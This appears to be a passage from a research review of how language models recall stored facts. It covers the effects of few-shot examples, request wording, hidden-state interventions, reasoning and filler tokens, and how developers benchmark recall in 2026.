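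In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute. In the training data, 80 filler tokens stood between a subject and its attribute, in place of words such as "is located in", and their pattern depended on the kind of attribute.

The model learned to give the right attribute after the subject and filler. The test then used bare pairs without the filler, like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,". The model's accuracy was close to zero, although it had stored the answers.

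Fine-tuning the model on bare pairs for half of the subjects also fixed this for the other half. Fine-tuning on pairs with one to five filler tokens in between had a similar result, so the model did not need practice on the exact test format. It had learned to work out which kind of attribute the examples shared, and could then apply this to facts it had learned earlier.

Large models can do this without special fine-tuning, as Wu and colleagues' pair lists showed. Web pages contain many tables, lists and quizzes, which may give large models the training that the small model lacked.

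To explain the mechanism, Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a simpler model with only attention heads. One head reads the answers in the examples and adds a point to every attribute of the same kind. Another reads the subject of the question and subtracts a point from every attribute that doesn't belong to it. After the examples about Niagara Falls and the Colosseum, the scores for the Parthenon would be:

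| Possible answer | Right kind of attribute | Belongs to another subject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric (its architectural style) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gothic | 0 | −1 | −1 |

When they trained such a model, two of its heads took on these roles.

In this mechanism, the relation comes entirely from the type of answer. The head that reads the examples uses only their answers, so "Colosseum, Canada" would work as well as "Colosseum, Italy". Huang and colleagues point out that this is possible because the relations have separate sets of answers. A country can only be the answer to "where is it?", so the type and relation views make the same prediction.

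Huang and colleagues let relations share answers, which makes it possible to tell the two views apart. In the example with Ann, Ben and Cara, all six relations have the same three cities as answers, so knowing that the answer is a city doesn't help identify the relation. If the prompt swapped Ann's and Ben's cities, the answers would still be cities, but the relation would change from "born in" to "works in".

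Mistral's response to false birth years is closer to this second case, because a model that used only the answers would not have reacted to Einstein being paired with the wrong year. However, large models may use both methods, depending on the relation. The heads behind GPT-J's function vectors attend mostly to the answers in the examples, which resembles the mechanism Vasudeva and colleagues describe. But by the middle layers, the hidden state at an answer can already contain information about its subject, so attention to answers doesn't show that a model ignores the pairing.

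### Learning how to respond to a request

A bare pair doesn't state the relation, but requests that do state it can also fail. They failed for one of Jang and colleagues' two copies of Pythia 410M. The copies differed only in their earlier training on other facts, which used plain statements for the first copy and five request forms for the second. The table shows how different kinds of earlier training affected recall of the new capitals when the request was in the list form, "- Capital of X:".

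| Earlier training | Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" |
|---|---|
| Other countries' capitals, as plain statements | 0.000 |
| Other countries' capitals, in five request forms | 0.977 |
| Currencies, in two request forms | 0.900 |
| Wrong capitals for other countries, in one request form | 0.639 |

The model learned most of what it needed to respond to the list form even from wrong capitals. The content of the earlier facts therefore mattered much less than their form. It's unclear whether the wrong answers caused the lower score of 0.639, because that copy of the model also received one request form instead of five.

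Training the first copy on the new capitals for four times as many updates left its accuracy at 0.000. But when Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts in the five request forms, accuracy on the remaining facts rose to 0.381, and with 20% it rose to 0.744. The copy could therefore apply what it learned from some facts to others.

Recall depended mainly on the last few words before the answer. The researchers tried 16 forms of the request on the first copy and counted how many final tokens each shared with the training sentence, "The capital of X is". Average accuracy was 0.02 with one shared token, 0.42 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.97 with four. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made almost no difference.

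Even with its earlier training, the second copy did not do well on every wording. It reached only 0.165 on "X's capital is", compared with 0.039 for the first copy.

### Changing the hidden state before the answer

Since the last few words mattered so much, Jang and colleagues examined the hidden state at the last token before the answer. They gave the first copy the request "- Capital of X:" and, at an early layer, replaced this hidden state with one from a different prompt. They left the rest of the request and the weights unchanged.

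| Source of the new hidden state | Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.000 |
| "The capital of X is", same country | 0.963 |
| "The capital of X is", different country | 0.951 |
| "The currency of X is" | 0.946 |
| "The population of X is" | 0.928 |
| "The weather today is" | 0.734 |
| Random numbers | 0.000 |

Conversely, replacing the hidden state after "The capital of X is" with the one from the list form lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023. A single hidden state could therefore allow or prevent recall of a stored fact.

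The new hidden state can't have supplied the answer, because a hidden state taken from text about another country or from a question about currency worked nearly as well. It also didn't need to supply the relation, which the request already stated. It seems to have signaled that a fact should come next. The result for the weather sentence suggests that much of this signal is just the difference between ending in "is" and ending in a colon.

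Most of the effect came from one direction in the hidden state. Jang and colleagues obtained it by comparing "The value of X is" with "The value of X:", neither of which mentions capitals. Adding this direction raised accuracy on the list form from 0.000 to 0.921. A direction derived from people's birth years worked almost as well for capitals as one derived from capitals.

While the model learned from the same plain statements as before, the researchers also shifted its hidden state before each answer towards the states that other request forms produce. When they then tested the model without any shifts, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after normal training and 0.100 after training with random shifts. So how a model can later recall a fact depends partly on its hidden state when it learned the fact.

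### When format gives access to facts

Cao and colleagues conclude that examples only signal type and format. Examples could still increase the number of facts a model can recall, because a change of form was enough to give Jang and colleagues' first copy access to capitals it had stored.

Examples may not have made facts more accessible in BERT, since they hardly changed the correct answer's average rank among answers of the same type. Most of LAMA's templates are close to ordinary sentences, which BERT had seen in training, so their form probably made few facts inaccessible. Bare lists are further from ordinary text, and examples may help more there.

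The size of the effect in small models does not reliably predict its size in large ones. Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Without earlier training on request forms, accuracy on the list form was 0.040 for Pythia 1.4B and 0.048 for Llama 3.2 1B, but 0.603 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The Qwen model had presumably learned more about such requests in its original training. The new facts were also all invented, and the model was trained on each one only about 11 times.

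A bigger gap is that all three studies changed the models' weights, whereas examples in a prompt do not. Work on task vectors and function vectors shows that examples can change the hidden state just before the answer, which is also where Jang and colleagues intervened. Researchers could easily test whether the two effects are the same by giving the copy that scored 0.000 a few solved cases in the list form, such as "- Capital of A: B", before asking about X. If its recall improved, they could repeat the test with wrong capitals in the examples to find out whether the form alone was enough.

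## Whether models that reason before answering still need examples

A user can tell a current chat model which fact to recall and how to write the answer, so examples add less information than they did for GPT-3. Many current models also write intermediate text before they answer, which researchers call reasoning or thinking. Reasoning helps with math problems that take several steps. It also improves factual recall, even when the question takes only one step, such as where a band first played, partly because the model writes down related facts before it answers.

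### Stored facts that only reasoning recovers

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 Gemini, GPT and Gemma models with and without reasoning and sampled eight answers to each question. They always switched reasoning off when testing whether a fact was stored, because a model that reasons might infer a missing fact from others. Together, the two tests sort facts into five groups.

| | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Not known |
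|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure |
| Not stored | (under 0.5% of facts, left out) | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of the facts they had not stored, which suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still failed to recall 11–12% of all facts.

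Reasoning helped most where recall without reasoning was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 points for the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for the most-visited fifth. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions, such as who first played at the Boardwalk, and 12 points on direct questions.

The 40–65% includes facts that were already partly accessible, because a model counts as knowing a fact only if it passes all four questions about it. If it always answers three of them correctly but answers the fourth correctly in only three of eight attempts, the fact counts as unknown. With two more correct answers to the fourth question, it would count as known.

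All four questions state what to look up, so an unclear relation can't explain most of these failures. Wording doesn't seem to explain them either, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests between questions that closely followed Wikipedia's text and more natural ones. Large models are evidently much less sensitive to the form of a request than the small Pythia models that Jang and colleagues trained, at least when both forms are clear questions.

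### The same models with reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues looked more closely at how reasoning helps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B because users can switch reasoning off in all three, which allows a comparison of the same weights with and without it. They used all 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 template-based questions from EntityQuestions about products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels, books' authors and people's spouses.

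Reasoning raised pass@k, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in k attempts, for every model and both sets of questions. The gap often widened as k grew to 100, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed, because a model without reasoning would also reach those answers eventually. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings up answers that are otherwise "effectively unreachable". Those answers may still be possible without reasoning but rare, since an answer with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 attempts.

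Reasoning does not seem to help mainly by breaking a question into steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its questions as needing only one step. Reasoning did not clearly help more on the questions labelled as more complex, though there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

Training can also improve recall without any reasoning or examples. *Beyond Reasoning* used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that are rewarded, here for being correct. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.15% to 46.39% on Natural Questions, even though the test excluded any fact that appeared in the training questions. In this case, the gap between the trained and untrained models did narrow with more attempts. The untrained model could usually reach the same facts within 256 attempts, so training had mostly made rare correct answers common.

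### Filler in place of reasoning

A model that writes more text before answering does more computation, whatever the text contains. To measure the effect of this extra computation alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy at one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
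|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.206 | 0.457 |
| Filler | 0.262 | 0.554 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 0.279 | 0.569 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis that left out 25 and 39 questions, so the comparison is rough. Even so, filler apparently produced most of the gain with one attempt. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage with many attempts, and no amount of filler matched it. On SimpleQA-Verified, more filler helped up to about 2,048 tokens and then began to hurt.

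To test whether the model works better merely because it is in its reasoning mode, the researchers also tried the phrase "Let me think." once. This did worse than the full-length filler. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct year, 2018, after the long filler but not after the single phrase.

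Filler conveys no answer type, relation or relevant fact, so its effect supports none of the three views of examples. It may mean that examples help partly by making the prompt longer. However, the filler came after the question, and examples normally come before it. In a GPT-style model, the hidden states at earlier tokens can't depend on later tokens, so the model can't use the examples' tokens to work on a question that comes after them.

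### Related facts with the answer removed

The reasoning on these questions rarely contained logical steps. It more often listed possible answers, recalled related facts or planned a web search that the model could not carry out. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts made the answer easier to retrieve, which they call factual priming. They tested this in four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted complete statements of fact from the reasoning.
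2. A second model call removed statements that only repeated the question.
3. Two further passes removed statements that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had originally given.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered again, with the remaining facts either added to the prompt with reasoning off or put in place of its reasoning.

For comparison, the researchers ran both versions with meaningless text of the same length. The facts did considerably better in both, and the short list recovered most of the pass@k gain from full reasoning. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

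In one example, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings, and the filtering then removed the statement about the tenth. Given the remaining facts in the prompt, with reasoning off, the model correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

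The filter kept statements that mentioned the correct answer as long as they did not connect it with the question. A stricter filter removed every statement containing the answer. The remaining statements helped less, but still clearly more than the meaningless text, so mentions of the answer can't explain the whole effect.

Some answer leakage may remain even then. If the model had already reached the correct answer while reasoning, the extracted facts could describe that person without giving the name. BERT had a similar advantage when Cao and colleagues masked the answer in a passage but left clues around it. Such clues would weaken the evidence for priming, but the reasoning would still count as factual recall, because the model wrote the clues itself without a document.

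### False facts in the reasoning

A model that writes its own facts can also write false ones. For 100 answers to each question, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact using web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checked facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

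Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which would exaggerate these differences. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question, using questions with at least ten pieces of reasoning that contained false facts and ten that didn't. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them and fitted a line. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference. Random variation in the success rates can lower the slope, so the real effect may be smaller. The comparison doesn't establish that false facts cause wrong answers, because a poor attempt at recall may produce both. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical reasoning would test this directly.

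Keeping only reasoning that stated facts modestly raised expected accuracy, from 27.9% to 30.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Also requiring all those facts to be correct raised it a little more, to 31.3% and 59.8%. This second filter relied on web search to check the facts, so a closed-book system could not use it as it stands.

### Self-written facts and supplied examples

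Self-written facts and supplied examples both put related facts before the answer, but they differ in what they have in common with the question. For Steve Jobs's birthplace, the added text might look like this:

| Text before the answer | Subject | Relation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: "Obama was born in Hawaii" | Different | Same | User |
| Self-written fact: "Jobs grew up in Cupertino" | Same | Different | Model's weights |
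| Retrieved passage about Jobs | Same | Any | Document |

The facts a model writes for itself do not always follow this pattern. The list of Nepalese kings pairs other numbers with other kings, much like the examples in a few-shot prompt. Unlike randomly chosen birthplaces, however, these pairs form a sequence that leads up to the answer.

For a model that reasons, examples can affect both the reasoning and the answer that follows. With x for the question, y for the answer, z for the reasoning and D for the examples,

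P(y | x, D) = Σ_z P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z, D)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. The first factor is the probability of that reasoning, and the second is the probability of the answer once the reasoning is in place. Examples that only show a short format would mainly change the second factor. Examples that lead the model to recall useful facts would change the first.

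The relation view and the content view both assume that a model can fail to recall facts it has stored, and the results of Calderon and colleagues support this assumption. They also show that stating the relation is often not enough. The experiment with extracted facts supports the content view more directly, since relevant facts helped even after the researchers removed the answer. But those facts came from the model's own reasoning about the question, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether Obama's birthplace helps a model recall Jobs's.

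Neither study tested few-shot examples. A direct test would use the same questions with and without examples, each with reasoning on and off, and grade answers by meaning rather than wording. Comparing same-relation examples with unrelated ones of the same answer type would then show whether the examples' relation or content still helps when a model reasons.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

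Reasoning alone doesn't put answers in the form a test expects. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked four reasoning models ordinary questions and told them to give a final answer, but showed them no examples. For three of the models, they also blocked the reasoning by forcing it to be empty. A second language model picked out one answer from each response, and Ma and Hewitt counted that answer as correct if it contained an accepted one.

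| Correct answers (%) | Reasoning blocked | Reasoning | Reasoning, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, TriviaQA | 45.2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Natural Questions | 24.6 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, TriviaQA | 41.4 | 55.1 | 56.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, TriviaQA | 11.8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |

Telling the models to think step by step added 0.8 points on average across the two sets of factual questions. It slightly lowered the mathematics scores of three models. Ma and Hewitt infer that reasoning models have learned to reason well about mathematics but not about their own stored facts. GPT-5.2 is an exception, because the instruction raised its mathematics score from 90.4% to 91.6%.

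GPT-OSS-20B scored only 36.5% on TriviaQA and 6.0% on Natural Questions under exact match, even with reasoning. Many of its answers therefore contained the right fact but not in the expected form. Examples seem to have corrected this kind of error in GPT-3.

Ma and Hewitt then trained the model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. An answer that matched exactly earned a full point, and one that only contained the correct answer earned half a point. The exact-match score rose by 27.1 points but the more lenient score rose by only 9.9, so most of the apparent improvement came from the form of the answers. A few short examples might have produced some of that improvement without training.

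### Few-shot prompts in mathematics and code

The best-known warning against examples concerns DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. They advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. According to the type view, these instructions do what examples would otherwise do.

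Newer studies mostly test mathematics, where an example usually includes a long worked solution. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gave five reasoning models DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems similar to the test question. One example lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that also draw on stored knowledge, three examples lowered accuracy by 4–8%.

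The models sometimes copied steps that did not fit the new problem or failed to adapt a useful method. In one case, the example forbade any two neighbouring items, while the test question forbade a person from having neighbours on both sides. The model wrongly ruled out all neighbouring pairs. Removing the examples after the model had written its reasoning but before it answered recovered some of the lost accuracy.

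Length may explain part of the harm. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. The retrieved examples were much longer, and using fewer of them to match the total length of the random ones restored accuracy to about 68.10%.

Other results favour examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and several other reasoning models improved on mathematics as the number of worked examples grew. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.18% with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. This shows that many examples can work better than a few, but not that they work better than none. Chung and colleagues also found that the most similar examples did worse on reasoning tasks than dissimilar or unselected ones, which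 may help explain why Wang and colleagues saw such large drops.

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains, but its baseline looks too low. With five examples, the 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, improved from 10.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from 14.4% to 55.4% on the MATH test, but Ma and Hewitt measured 64.9% for the same model on MATH without examples. In Ge and colleagues' baseline, where the models were prompted directly, many responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so the examples may have helped mainly by getting the models to reason at all.

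*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that worked examples mainly help recent strong models match the expected output format and do not improve their reasoning. *CODE-DITING* (2025) provides similar but weaker evidence from code evaluation. R1-distilled models judged programs most accurately with the plainest prompt, but the more elaborate prompts differed from it in more than their examples.

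Examples can still help with unfamiliar formats. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string. Going from one example to four raised Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy from 0.819 to 0.886 with reasoning and from 0.899 to 0.952 without it. The model was less accurate with reasoning in both cases, so reasoning did not replace the extra examples.

These findings do not transfer directly to factual recall. A worked solution can mislead a model that copies its method, but a factual example such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" contains no method. Short factual examples may therefore do less harm than long mathematical ones, but they also give less useful information to a model that already understands the question.

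### How developers test recall in 2026

Current tests often give base models examples and chat models instructions. DeepSeek's reports show both practices on SimpleQA-Verified. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives each base model 25 examples and scores the answers by exact match. The base models scored 30.1% (V4-Flash), 42.3% (V4.1-Flash) and 55.2% (V4-Pro).

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pass@1 for the finished chat models in different reasoning modes. Scores range from 23.1% to 57.9%, with the highest from V4-Pro at maximum reasoning effort. The V4-Pro base model with 25 examples scored only 2.7 points below that maximum. This small gap does not show that examples are almost as good as reasoning, because the two models have different weights and exact match may have rejected some of the base model's correct answers.

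Later training can change recall considerably even when it does not focus on facts. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's SimpleQA score rose from 17.8% at an early stage of development to 28.2% at the next, after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. A fair test of whether examples help recall would therefore keep the weights and the scoring fixed and change only the prompt.

Benchmarks for chat models generally rely on instructions. *SimpleQA Verified* uses each model's standard settings and no tools, because tools make scores nearly perfect. Calderon and colleagues ask for only a short answer and grade it by meaning, so examples of the expected wording would help a model little.

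Using the same number of examples for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison either. *Measuring Hong Kong Massive Multi-Task Language Understanding* (2025) tested chat models on knowledge of Hong Kong and other subjects. Adding one example sharply lowered the scores of Llama 3 8B and GLM-4 9B but raised those of Yi 1.5 9B and Mistral Small. Ranking these models by only their zero-shot or only their one-shot scores would favour some over others, so a comparison should include both.
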